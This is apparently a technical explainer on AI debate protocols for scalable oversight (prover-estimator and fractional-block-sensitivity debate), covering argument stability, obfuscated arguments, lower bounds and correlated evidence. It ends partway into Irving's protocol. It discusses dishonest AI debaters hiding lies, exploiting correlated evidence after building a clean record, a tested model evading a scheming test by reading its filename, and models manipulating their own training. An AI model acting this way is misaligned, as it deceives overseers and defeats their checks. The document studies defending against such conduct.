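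This explains how small differences at each step led to outright disagreement about the answer in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates. If an argument needs every step to be true, differences of four percentage points at each of 25 steps are enough to produce complete disagreement.

Close votes are almost as bad as long proofs, and a common check for fragile conclusions may miss them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to the sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, in which researchers drop each study in turn and see whether the conclusion changes. A majority of 51 out of 99 studies passes this test, since dropping one supporting study still leaves 50 out of 98 in favor. But its $\rho$ is 25.5, so a 1% error rate on individual studies could become an error rate of about 25% on the conclusion.

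Arguments with many separate pieces of evidence and a clear margin are stable, even if they also depend on one indispensable premise. In UK AISI's example, a debater elaborates the question before presenting the evidence. If the evidence is the 66-of-99 majority, the fractional block sensitivity of the whole argument is 1 for the elaboration plus 3.9 for the studies, or 4.9. The elaboration is a single point of failure, but its error rate enters the total only once. Arguments become unstable when they have many such points, because a mistake at any one of them can make the final answer wrong.

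An answer's reliability depends on the judge's error rate as well as on $\rho$. Asking the judge the original question directly has a $\rho$ of 1, since there is nothing to aggregate, but the judge may do little better than guess. Breaking the question down lowers the judge's error rate on each question but increases the factor by which errors can grow. Suppose the judge is wrong 30% of the time when answering the whole question directly. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, debate guarantees an improvement only if the judge's error rate on the small questions is below about 0.5%.

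## How debate protocols use stability

Stability helps a debate protocol because it prevents a dishonest debater from supporting a wrong answer with arbitrarily small errors. If errors grow by at most a factor of ρ at each level, an error in the top answer requires an error at least 1/ρ times as large one level below.

Two debate protocols rely on stability. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in July 2026, Bob gives probabilities for Alice's subclaims. In fractional-block-sensitivity debate (FBS debate), which Li and colleagues introduced in October 2026, Bob checks how sensitive Alice's argument is and then picks a subclaim at random. The three-level drug debate, in which every claim splits into 99 subclaims, can illustrate both protocols, with ρ set to 4.

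### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

With Alice as the prover and Bob as the estimator, the debate runs as follows.

1. Alice answers the original question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true. The protocol draws a yes or no at random with Bob's probability, and Alice earns a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
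3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over the answers to the subclaims, which covers how they depend on one another as well as how likely each one is.
4. The protocol draws a full set of answers from Bob's distribution and applies the aggregator. If Alice said "too low", she earns the result (1 or 0) minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she earns the reverse, and "about right" earns nothing.
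5. Alice picks one subclaim. Bob's probability for it becomes the one in dispute, and they go back to step 2.

At the bottom of the tree, the judge's answer replaces the random draw. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence for this last question, so Alice can't tailor it to the path the debate took.

The middle rounds test whether Bob's probabilities agree with one another. Suppose he gives the drug claim a probability of 0.3, but then gives 66 of the studies a probability of 0.97 each, independently, of favoring the drug. A set of answers drawn from his distribution will almost always contain a majority for the drug. If Alice said that 0.3 was too low, she earns about 0.7 times the stake for that round.

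The rounds count down from $d$ to 0, and the reward in round $k$ is

$$r_k = \rho^{-k}\, a_k \left(M_D(x, y^k, z^k) - \hat{p}_k\right),$$

where $\hat{p}_k$ is the probability in dispute, $z^k$ is the random draw and $a_k$ is 1, −1 or 0 depending on the direction Alice named. In round 0 the judge's answer replaces $M_D$. The stake therefore grows by a factor of ρ each round. In the drug debate, the opening reward is worth 1/256, the next three rounds have stakes of 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the judge's question has a stake of 1. Bob's payoff is always minus Alice's. The printed protocol leaves the opening reward out of its final total, but both halves of the proof count it.

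### Why an honest Alice needs a stable argument

Completeness is the guarantee that Alice can win with a correct claim. It has two conditions here. She must be able to answer every subclaim in her own argument correctly, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call provability, and the argument must be ρ-stable at every step. If each condition fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, then on at least $1 - 2\gamma$ of them her expected payoff is at least

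$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}},$$

whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

To see why, suppose Bob lies about the original claim and then tries to return gradually to the truth before the judge answers. Let $\varepsilon_{d+1}$ be his error on the original claim, and let $\varepsilon_k$ be the largest error among the subclaim probabilities he gives in round $k$. Alice always names the right direction and pursues the subclaim where his error is largest. Bob's expected gains and losses, relative to telling the truth throughout, are as follows.

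- He gains $\rho^{-(d+1)}\varepsilon_{d+1}$ at the start, because the random draw matches Alice's answer less often.
- In round $k$ he pays for the error $\varepsilon_{k+1}$ that he brings from the round before. New errors of size $\varepsilon_k$ can hide at most $\rho\varepsilon_k$ of it, because the argument is ρ-stable. His gain is at most $\rho^{-k}(\rho\varepsilon_k - \varepsilon_{k+1})$, which is usually a loss.
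- He loses $\varepsilon_1$ when the judge answers.

The total is at most

$$-\varepsilon_1 + \sum_{k=1}^{d} \rho^{-k}\left(\rho\,\varepsilon_k - \varepsilon_{k+1}\right) + \rho^{-(d+1)}\varepsilon_{d+1}.$$

The sum telescopes. The positive term in round $k$ is $\rho^{-(k-1)}\varepsilon_k$, which cancels the negative term in round $k-1$, so only $\varepsilon_1 - \rho^{-d}\varepsilon_{d+1}$ remains. The judge's question cancels $\varepsilon_1$, and the total becomes

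$$\left(\rho^{-(d+1)} - \rho^{-d}\right)\varepsilon_{d+1}.$$

This is negative whenever $\rho > 1$ and Bob lied about the original claim, so he does best by being honest. When he is honest, Alice is left with exactly $1/\rho^{d+1}$.

The July 2026 paper misprints the first term of the sum, $-\varepsilon_1$, as $+\varepsilon_0$. The term is negative because Bob loses this amount, and its index is 1 because the judge tests a probability that Bob gave in round 1. With the correct term, the sum gives the result the paper states, so the theorem is unaffected.

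In the drug debate, if Bob is certain of the wrong answer, he gains 1/256 at the start. If he then tells the truth about the studies in the next round, he loses the full stake of 1/64. He could instead hide the lie for one round by putting an error of 1/4 on each supporting study, then keep hiding it with errors of 1/16 on the claims below and 1/64 on the next level. His error shrinks by a factor of four each time, but the stake grows by a factor of four, so he only delays the loss until the judge's question, where he still loses 1/64.

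Now suppose that Alice's argument is a proof with 970,299 steps, all correct and all necessary, arranged in the same three levels. Bob says the theorem is certainly false. He then says that exactly one of the 99 parts contains an error but he has no idea which, so he gives each part a probability of 98/99 of being correct. This is consistent with his first answer and loses him no points. He does the same at the next two levels. When the judge confirms the last step, Bob's probability for it is wrong by only 1/970,299, so Alice earns about a millionth of a point for her correct proof instead of 1/256.

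Alice would earn almost the same if the proof did contain an error that neither debater could find. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases and rejects both. But it needs only one stable argument for a true claim, and training should push her towards that argument if she can find it.

### Why catching a dishonest Alice does not need stability

Suppose that Alice's claim is false, that exactly one of her $q$ subclaims is false, and that neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of $1 - 1/q$. Alice picks one and says its probability is too low. With probability $1 - 1/q$ the subclaim is true and she gains $1/q$, and with probability $1/q$ it is false and she loses $1 - 1/q$. Her expected gain is zero, as it would be if she said "too high", and this calculation does not use stability.

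Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to reviewing a program with all its logic in one giant function. A reviewer can be confident that there are bugs without being able to point to one, and the programmer may well be unable to either.

In general, Bob needs probabilities that Alice cannot tell apart from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a fairly small circuit can produce them if it may consult Alice's own strategy. Their construction begins by giving every possible set of answers the same probability. If some test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish Bob's answers from the correct ones on average, the construction shifts his probabilities to defeat that test, then looks for another. A standard result on gradient descent limits how many shifts it can need. Bob then has a strategy that keeps Alice's expected payoff at or below

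$$\frac{\mathbb{P}[A(x) = L(x)]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where the numerator is the fraction of questions she answers correctly and η is an error that shrinks as Bob's circuit grows.

In the drug debate, an honest Alice with stable arguments gets an average payoff of at least 1/256 (about 0.0039) per question. If she answers only 90% of questions correctly, Bob can limit her to 0.0035 plus η. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if training reaches the right kind of equilibrium, Alice answers more than $1 - 5\varepsilon$ of questions correctly, where ε can be arbitrarily small if η is at most $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$. Her average payoff also helps check whether training has worked, since it falls below a known threshold if she cannot find stable arguments that she can defend.

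Several things limit the result's practical use. Bob's circuit grows in proportion to $q2^{3q}$, because he has to represent a distribution over all $2^q$ possible sets of answers. With 99 studies, $2^{3q}$ is about $10^{89}$, so Alice would have to reach the studies through several small splits, and extra splits can increase the total growth in error. Constructing Bob's circuit also requires the correct answers at every step, so the proof shows that a good Bob exists but doesn't provide a way to build him. Under the equilibrium theorem, provability and stability can each fail on at most a fraction $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions. To guarantee that Alice is right more than 95% of the time in the three-level drug debate, each can fail on at most one question in 25,600.

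Bob must also be about as capable as Alice. When a forum commenter asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob did not, Irving replied that the two should be the same or similar models, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob could not defend against.

### Fractional-block-sensitivity debate

Li and colleagues use the same condition on arguments but drop the probabilities. At each level:

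1. Alice breaks the current claim into subclaims and marks each one true or false. If the aggregator does not turn her marks into the answer she is defending, she loses immediately.
2. Bob computes the fractional block sensitivity of the aggregator at Alice's marks, using the dual linear program. If it is greater than the limit ρ, she loses immediately.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight $t_i$ in the dual program. Alice then has to defend her mark for that subclaim.

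At the bottom level, the judge answers the question Bob has reached, and Alice wins if her mark matches the judge's answer. She always wins if she is right about the original claim and has a stable argument whose questions she can answer at every level.

In the drug debate, she has to mark at least 66 of the 99 studies as supporting the drug, because marking 65 would give a ρ of 4.06, which is too high. The dual weights are equal for the 66 studies and zero for the rest, so Bob picks one of the 66 at random. If the claim is false, at most 49 studies really support the drug, so at least 17 of the 66 marks are wrong. Bob therefore has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of picking a study that is marked wrongly.

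The same reasoning works for any aggregator. Suppose that Alice is defending a wrong answer, and let $B$ be the set of subclaims she has marked incorrectly. Correcting exactly those marks would give the right answer, which is different from hers, so $B$ is a sensitive block. Every sensitive block has a total dual weight of at least 1. The weight on all the subclaims together is at most ρ, or she would already have lost. Therefore

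$$\mathbb{P}[\text{Bob picks a subclaim in } B] = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} t_i}{\sum_j t_j} \geq \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

If he does, Alice has to defend a wrong answer again at the next level, where the same argument applies. Over $d$ levels,

$$\mathbb{P}[\text{Alice loses}] \geq \rho^{-d}.$$

With ρ = 4 and $d$ = 3, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim. Running the protocol 293 times raises the chance to 99%, and the judge answers at most one question per run. Checking the whole tree would require answers to 99³ = 970,299 questions. Alice's work is also manageable, since she marks only 99 subclaims at each of three levels per run. The 2023 debate protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras needs only one human answer in total, but the debaters must write out the whole argument.

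Bob has to understand the structure of Alice's argument well enough to see which subclaims matter, but he doesn't need to know which of her marks are wrong. The guarantee therefore holds even if she knows far more than he does about drug trials. This answers the commenter's worry about a flaw that only Alice can see.

Alice still does badly when her claim is true but only a thin majority of studies supports it. If 51 studies support the drug and she marks only those, she fails the sensitivity check. If she exaggerates by marking 66, she has to defend 15 false marks, and Bob picks one of them 23% of the time. To Bob, this looks much like a false claim with 17 false marks.

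The proof also assumes that the judge's answers are correct. If the judge were wrong 1% of the time, independently in each run, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 293 runs about 95% of the time, so a single loss would no longer be enough to reject Alice. Instead, one would have to distinguish an honest Alice's loss rate of 1% from a dishonest Alice's rate of at least about 2.5%, which takes many more runs.

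### Why no protocol of this kind can do much better

The number of human answers that FBS debate needs grows in proportion to $\rho^d$. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can reduce this number by more than a constant factor if its only information about human judgement comes from asking questions. Their result holds even when an honest Bob and the judge are combined into a single checker that sees the entire tree, chooses each question based on earlier answers, and can communicate with Alice without limit.

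Suppose every node in a tree of depth $d$ has fractional block sensitivity at least $\rho$, and no question appears twice. The whole tree then has fractional block sensitivity at least $\rho^d$, so its sensitive blocks are spread widely over the questions at the bottom. If the checker asks $m$ of these questions, there is at least one sensitive block that it looks into with probability at most $m\rho^{-d}$.

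Now imagine a second human judge who gives the opposite answers on that block and the same answers everywhere else. The correct answer at the top is different for this judge, but the checker sees no difference unless it happens to ask a question in the block. Its chance of accepting the claim can therefore differ between the two judges by at most $m\rho^{-d}$. To be right with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ in both cases, it needs

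$$m \geq (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d.$$

For ρ = 4, $d$ = 3 and an error rate of 1%, that is at least 63 questions, compared with 293 runs for FBS debate.

The step of the proof that uses the second judge depends on treating human judgement as a black box. It assumes that any pattern of answers is possible, so knowing how someone assessed forty studies doesn't help predict how they will assess the next one, although real people are more predictable. Complexity theorists have much stronger protocols for problems where the verifier can look inside the computation, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that these will carry over, because one would have to "read the code" of human judgement. They leave open whether some weaker assumption about people would be enough.

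### How the two protocols compare

| | Prover-estimator debate | FBS debate |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's task | Give probabilities that Alice cannot improve on | Compute the sensitivity, then sample |
| Who picks the next subclaim | Alice | Bob, at random |
| What happens to an unstable argument | Alice's expected payoff can fall close to zero | Alice loses immediately |
| Guarantee against false claims | On average over questions | For every question |
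| Equilibrium | Stackelberg, with Alice leading | Dominant strategies |

The average-case guarantee of prover-estimator debate allows some lies to succeed. If Alice answers 1% of questions wrongly and Bob's error η is larger than 1% of the honest payoff, the theorem does not imply that lying lowers her payoff. Her wrong answers might also all concern one important topic. In FBS debate, a false answer on any topic has at least a $\rho^{-d}$ chance of losing in each run.

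In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then plays the best response to it. Prover-estimator debate needs this order because the proof constructs Bob's strategy from Alice's, and a Bob suited to one Alice may do badly against another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend training Bob for several steps after each change to Alice.

Li and colleagues call the honest strategies in FBS debate dominant, meaning that they can stay the same whatever the opponent does. The word is slightly too strong for a single run, because if Bob could see the flaw, he would do better to go straight to it than to sample. With enough runs, sampling finds nearly every false claim, so he has little reason to do anything else. Li and colleagues expect this kind of equilibrium to be much easier to train for, but they do not test this.

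### Checking one AI system without an opponent

Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally capable systems, one of which tells the truth. Their alternative uses a single AI system and requires the computation to be ε-robust, meaning its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong.

In the simplest version, Alice works through the whole computation and lists every question to the judge with the answer she expects. She sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, after which she cannot change any entry without detection. She then gives a cryptographic proof that the listed answers lead to her conclusion. Finally, the verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random, asks Alice to reveal them, and checks each one with a person. If more than a fraction ε of the entries are wrong, the chance that the verifier misses all of them is at most

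$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon} \leq e^{-2} \approx 13.5\%.$$

If fewer are wrong, the conclusion is still correct because the computation is robust.

For a single vote that splits 66 to 33, ε is 16/99 and the verifier needs 13 questions. If every vote in the three-level tree splits that way, it needs about 395. FBS debate reaches the same confidence with about 117, because Bob does not waste questions on studies that Alice already counts against the drug. The first protocol also requires Alice to work out all 970,299 answers in advance, whereas in FBS debate she only answers the subclaims along Bob's path. Li and colleagues describe the two frameworks as incomparable, because Chen and colleagues' framework needs an explicit description of the whole computation at the start.

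The most important difference is that an unstable argument can make Alice lose in either debate protocol when she is right, but can let her win in the single-system protocol when she is wrong. Suppose that exactly 49 of the 99 studies support the drug and Alice falsely reports that one more does. Her list now shows a majority, and the single-system protocol's 13 random checks would find the false entry only about 13% of the time. In FBS debate, she would lose immediately for claiming a majority of only 50. It would therefore be unsafe to use the single-system protocol without good evidence that the task is robust, and Chen and colleagues list which realistic tasks are robust as an open problem.

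The black-box premise can make a large difference to how many questions the verifier needs. If the judge's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, one question is enough, even for an unstable computation. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a false list of answers will almost certainly be wrong at a randomly chosen point. A database can be encoded this way, but there is no reason to think that human judgement has this structure.

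### Whether this solves obfuscated arguments

Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem with Christiano in 2020, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's forum post in 2025. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading.

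Jacob Pfau asked Barnes whether she had already known that the problem only affected completeness, since the new result ought to matter to most people. Barnes replied that she had always seen it that way, since the 2020 post was about telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in that post.

Barnes saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because most things a debater knows have a short, stable argument. She thought it was easy to find things a debater knows that lack such an argument, but they might be uncommon, and the honest debaters in her experiments could perhaps have relied more on independent evidence. Second, someone might design a protocol that detects when the debaters would know where any flaw was. For example, a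 mathematician can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, even though the full proof is long and unstable, whereas nobody can tell which interval contains a factor of a large number.

Irving agreed with her and said later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. He said his team hoped to run more studies with human participants and build datasets designed to reveal it. The post had already included the caveat that the paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. The July 2026 version of the paper keeps its title, but the claim in its abstract is only to "mitigate" the problem.

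The October results mostly support Barnes. In the same discussion she wrote that stability trades off against compactness, and that what matters is how quickly one gets evidence of who is lying. In FBS debate that rate is at least $\rho^{-d}$ per run. A 60-step argument in which every step is necessary has a ρ of 60, so it is about as hard to check as the three-level drug debate. An argument with a million necessary steps is impractical to check, and the lower bound rules out any better protocol that treats human judgement as a black box. Her second hope would therefore need a protocol that learns something about the judge's answers without asking for them. Li and colleagues suggest that Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice might help, but they do not yet know how to use it.

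## Redundant evidence and correlated mistakes

A proof with 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100 however Alice divides it up. She could try to fix this by giving several separate pieces of evidence for each step and deciding the step by majority vote among them.

### A vote on every step

Suppose the judge is wrong about each piece of evidence 10% of the time, and the mistakes are independent. With one piece per step, the judge will almost certainly see an error somewhere in a correct 100-step proof, because the chance of getting all 100 steps right is about 1 in 38,000. With three pieces per step, a vote goes wrong only if at least two of them fail:

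$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%.$$

With nine pieces of evidence, a step comes out wrong only if at least five of them fail, which happens 0.089% of the time. The whole proof then comes out wrong at most 8.9% of the time. With 21 pieces, the error rate for a single step falls to about 1 in 740,000.

The Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how often independent events stray far from their average, gives the general pattern. If each of $n$ pieces is wrong with probability $p < 1/2$, then

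$$\mathbb{P}[\text{majority wrong}] \leq \left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^n.$$

For $p = 0.1$ this is $0.6^n$. The bound is loose (it gives 1% for nine pieces), but it shows that the error rate falls exponentially as Alice adds evidence.

### The 2025 construction

Theorem 8.3 of the 2025 preprint by Brown-Cohen and colleagues turns this into a method for making any proof stable. It assumes a true oracle $\mathcal{O}^*$, which is always right, and a noisy human oracle $\mathcal{O}$. For every question $u$ that the proof puts to a human, there must be $s$ supporting questions $v^1, \dots, v^s$ such that

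$$\mathbb{P}\left[\mathcal{O}(v^j) = \mathcal{O}^*(u) \mid \text{all the other answers}\right] \geq 1 - \delta,$$

where δ is very small. Each supporting question is therefore nearly certain to give the right answer, whatever the judge said about the others. The preprint notes that a reliability of 2/3 would also do, at the cost of more evidence.

The construction takes a majority vote over κ copies before every logical step, at every level of the tree. The copies can't share evidence, so in a tree with d levels, each question at the bottom needs $s = \kappa^d$ independent pieces of evidence. With nine copies and three levels, each question needs 729 pieces.

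Suppose each claim depends on $w$ subclaims, all of which must be true. If each copy is wrong with probability at most δ, the vote over κ copies is wrong with probability at most δ/w. Summing over the $w$ subclaims gives δ again, so the judge's errors do not grow from the subclaims to the larger claim. By the same calculation, if Bob shifts each probability by up to ε, the votes reduce the effect on the larger claim to ε/2, which gives the preprint's ρ of 1/2.

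This second calculation fails under the July 2026 definition of stability, which allows Bob's errors to depend on one another. Even if the evidence is independent, Bob can give a distribution in which five of the nine pieces fail together. The ρ of the 100-step proof then rises from 100 to 180, so voting makes the argument less stable. The 2025 proof of the main theorem used this construction to get its stable decomposition. The corrected theorem instead assumes that Alice already has a ρ-stable argument.

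Voting can still make the judge's own answers more reliable. In the FBS debate that Li and colleagues propose, a 1% error rate in the judge's answers usually makes an honest Alice lose at least one of 293 runs. If the judge instead decided each answer by majority vote over five independent pieces of evidence, this would happen only about 0.3% of the time.

Prover-estimator debate is safe without stability, because an unstable argument can only make Alice lose when she deserved to win. With the vote, however, the majority may be wrong if the pieces of evidence are not independent, and the protocol then rewards the wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that one must know the independence condition holds to trust the new computation, and that this condition "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles".

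### When the pieces fail together

Different pieces of evidence about one question often share a source. A replication of study 41, a reanalysis of its data and an expert's review may all rely on the same faulty measurement. Bowkis and colleagues see three sources of correlation in AI research: the AI agents share weights and training data, the human reviewers share biases, and the studies share assumptions and methods. They imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe. If all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, they provide much weaker evidence than ten independent papers would.

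*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* applies this to the 2025 theorem. It is an unreviewed forum post, and its self-taught author asks readers to check the reasoning. If every piece of evidence shares a blind spot that comes up with probability $p$, the majority is also wrong with probability $p$, however many pieces Alice adds.

A pattern in which just over half the pieces fail together is worse than this blind spot, which the post incorrectly describes as the worst case. Failures beyond a bare majority don't change the outcome, so at the same error rate per piece, such a pattern can occur almost twice as often.

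| Pieces of evidence, each wrong 10% of the time | Majority wrong if errors are independent | If all fail together | If a bare majority fails together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10% | 15% |
| 9 | 0.089% | 10% | 18% |
| 21 | 0.00014% | 10% | 19.1% |
| 99 | below 10⁻²¹% | 10% | 19.8% |

Most real correlations are weaker than this. Let $r$ be the correlation between the errors of any two pieces. Each error has variance $p(1-p)$ and each pair has covariance $r\,p(1-p)$, so the share of $n$ pieces that are wrong has variance

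$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(1 + (n-1)r\right).$$

With $m$ independent pieces the variance would be $p(1-p)/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

As $n$ grows, $m$ approaches $1/r$ but never exceeds it. If $r = 0.01$, 100 pieces of evidence are worth about 50 independent ones, 1,000 are worth about 91, and no number of pieces is worth more than 100.

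Even this is too optimistic as a guide to risk, because two votes with the same variance can have very different chances of a wrong majority. With errors at 10%, a vote over 100 truly independent pieces would fail less than once in $10^{22}$ tries. If all one knows is that the effective number is $m$, the strongest general guarantee comes from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which the post also uses:

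$$\mathbb{P}[\text{majority wrong}] \leq \frac{p(1-p)}{p(1-p) + m\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p\right)^2}.$$

For $m = 100$ this limit is 0.56%. Mistakes can come very close to it, for instance if slightly more than half the pieces fail on about 0.56% of occasions and just under 10% of them fail the rest of the time. An effective number of 100 therefore guarantees an error rate below about 1 in 180, which is useful but much weaker than the guarantee the Chernoff bound seems to give.

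### What an audit could find

Checking one piece of evidence per debate cannot reveal a blind spot. If $p$ is 10%, an auditor who does this for 1,000 past debates should find about 100 mistakes whether or not there is a blind spot.

Checking two pieces from each debate would be much more informative, because both pieces would be wrong in about 10 of the 1,000 debates if errors were independent and in about 100 if they came from a complete blind spot.

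Weak correlations are much harder to detect. With $r = 0.01$, the expected number of double mistakes rises only from 10 to 10.9. The standard error of an estimate of $r$ from $N$ independent pairs is roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the auditor would need about 40,000 pairs before 0.01 was two standard errors from zero. Checking all nine pieces in a debate gives 36 pairs, so the auditor would need about 1,100 debates. The auditor also has to know the correct answer for every piece, and people use debate when correct answers are hard to obtain.

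The post suggests that a protocol could put the estimated correlation into the inequality above and not rely on a vote whose possible error rate is too high. This seems sensible for ordinary, recurring correlations, but it has several gaps.

- Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two papers are correlated. For example, one can arrange the errors in 99 pieces so that every pair is uncorrelated and the majority still fails about 0.5% of the time. The Chebyshev limit allows for this, but anyone who took zero correlation as proof of independence would expect almost no failures.
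- A blind spot that appears in one debate in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of being absent from an audit of 1,000 debates.
- Correlations can change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a new model that learns to manipulate its own training. All the papers that had ruled this out would then fail together, and past debates would have given no warning.
- Alice chooses which evidence to present. As the post notes, a patient debater could build up a clean record before exploiting a correlation.

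Another option, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest, is to ask the debaters to argue about whether the evidence is independent. But the judge would then need evidence about independence, and those pieces of evidence might also miss the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues consider using an AI agent to pick out a few key papers. This would leave fewer correlations to model, but reviewers would have to trust the agent's choice.

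### Reliable circuits and natural language

Brown-Cohen and colleagues took their construction from the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed in a 1956 paper how to build reliable circuits from unreliable components. He repeated each part of the computation and used majority votes to remove errors before they could accumulate.

Suppose a gate takes the majority of three independent inputs, each wrong with probability $x$, and the gate itself gives the opposite output with probability $e$. Its output is wrong with probability

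$$x' = e + (1 - 2e)(3x^2 - 2x^3).$$

If $e$ is 1% and the inputs start out fairly reliable, the error rate settles at about 1.03%, however many layers of such gates follow. If $e$ is 20%, the error rate drifts towards 50%, where the output is no better than chance. The boundary is at $e = 1/6$. Later threshold theorems, including those for quantum computers, have the same form. If the components fail less often than some fixed rate, enough redundancy can make a computation of any length reliable.

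UK AISI asks for theorems like these for natural-language arguments. Some arguments already behave this way when errors are independent. Suppose every claim in the three-level drug debate splits 66 to 33 in favour of its correct answer, and the judge gets 30% of the questions at the bottom wrong. Then about 7% of the answers one level up are wrong, and fewer than 1 in 100,000 are wrong at the level above that.

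The main obstacle to a general theorem is the difficulty of getting independent copies. Faults in three copies of a gate are nearly independent, but if Alice writes the same argument three times, the judge will probably make the same mistake three times. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, distinguishes random noise in human answers, which more sampling can overcome, from systematic error. A threshold theorem based on repetition would deal only with the random noise.

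An engineer can also measure how often a gate fails by giving it inputs with known outputs, but this doesn't work for a judge on the hardest questions in a debate, because nobody knows the answers. Bowkis and colleagues expect some subtasks to remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree, so it may be impossible to tell whether the judge's error rate is below the threshold.

### Accidental and deliberate mistakes

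UK AISI also hopes that protocols could tolerate less stable arguments if the mistakes in them were accidental. In the drug debate, 17 well-chosen mistakes always overturn the majority, but if the judge misreads each of the 99 studies independently with a 30% chance, the majority survives about 93% of the time.

A similar difference can exist at a single point of failure. Before presenting any evidence, Alice has to say what "the drug works" means. Suppose there are 20 plausible outcome measures, and the drug appears to work on only one of them, by chance. If Alice picks a measure at random, she will mislead the judge 5% of the time, but if she looks at the results first, she can do it every time.

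For random errors, a suitable measure is noise sensitivity, from the theory of Boolean functions. It is the chance that a function's output changes when each input flips independently with some small probability. Using it in place of ρ-stability would be risky, because a debater trained to win does not make mistakes at random.

Some accidents are also as harmful as sabotage. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that writes a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The model being tested could read the filename and behave well during the test. A theorem that assumes accidents are mild would have to exclude such cases, and nobody has proposed a condition that does.

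In a comment on UK AISI's agenda, Irving describes a more cautious approach that ignores intent. It assumes that people are wrong about some unknown fraction ε of questions. The protocol checks whether any choice of those questions could change the final answer and, if so, reports uncertainty. In the three-level drug debate, wrong answers to a well-chosen 0.5% of the questions are enough to change the result, so the protocol would have to report uncertainty for any larger ε, even though random errors on 30% of the questions would almost never change the result.

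## What can be proved and what has to be tested

The claim that a debate protocol gives stable verdicts depends on several assumptions about arguments, people and training, and no single method can check them all.

| Assumption | Status | Condition or gap |
|---|---|---|
| A written-out aggregator has a sensitivity of at most ρ | Computable | Only for few subclaims or a simple rule |
| Errors grow by at most ρ^d over the whole tree | Proved under conditions | Every node must be ρ-stable |
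| An informal argument is stable | None of these | Someone must first write it out as an aggregator |
| The pieces of evidence are independent | None of these | Data can reveal some correlations but can't rule out all of them |
| The judge is rarely wrong | Estimated from data | Only on questions with known answers |
| The judge's mistakes don't fall where they do most damage | None of these | A debater may choose where they fall |
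| Honest debate is an equilibrium | Proved under conditions | Alice needs stable arguments whose subclaims she can answer |
| Training reaches that equilibrium | None of these so far | Tests can show that it has not |

### Sensitivity on paper and in prose

An aggregator's sensitivity can be calculated if its rule is written out. The dual linear program has one constraint for each sensitive block, so $q$ subclaims can produce up to $2^q - 1$ constraints, which is 1,023 for ten subclaims and about $6 \times 10^{29}$ for 99. A plain majority vote has a formula that makes the program unnecessary, but the sensitivity of an arbitrary rule over 99 subclaims may be infeasible to compute. Even deciding whether any change in the answers would alter such a rule's output is as hard as the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

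The calculation also needs a set of answers to start from. If Alice marks 66 of the 99 studies as supporting the drug, the sensitivity at her marks is 3.9. If only 51 actually do, the sensitivity at the correct answers is 25.5. Li and colleagues' protocol uses only her marks, so Bob can do the calculation. The completeness theorem for prover-estimator debate uses the correct answers, which nobody has when the question is hard.

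A low ρ also doesn't show that the aggregator is the right one. For example, if companies left their failed trials unpublished, most published studies could support a drug that doesn't work. The majority vote would then be wrong, but its ρ would still be 3.9.

Most arguments come as prose with no aggregator attached. Suppose Alice writes that the three largest trials all found a benefit, and that most of the other 96 did too (63 of them, in fact). One can read this in at least three ways:

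- If she needs both statements, ρ is 3 for the large trials plus 4.2 for the others, or 7.2.
- If either statement would be enough, ρ is 3.
- If she is just describing one vote over 99 trials, ρ is 3.9.

Over three levels, errors could grow by a factor of about 370 on the first reading and 27 on the second. The text doesn't make clear which reading to use, so someone has to choose.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that claims divide into precise ones, like mathematical proofs, and fuzzy ones that rest on noisy evidence. Debaters could then prove the precise subclaims in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and debate only the fuzzy ones. A long statistical analysis may not divide this way, because every step can be necessary and still require judgement.

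### Irving's protocol for errors in unknown places

In his 2025 post for UK AISI, Irving builds a protocol that assumes the judge is wrong about an unknown fraction, at most ε, of the questions drawn from some distribution μ. Bob chooses a classifier $R$, which labels every possible question 0 or 1, and the protocol adds two rules to the debate.

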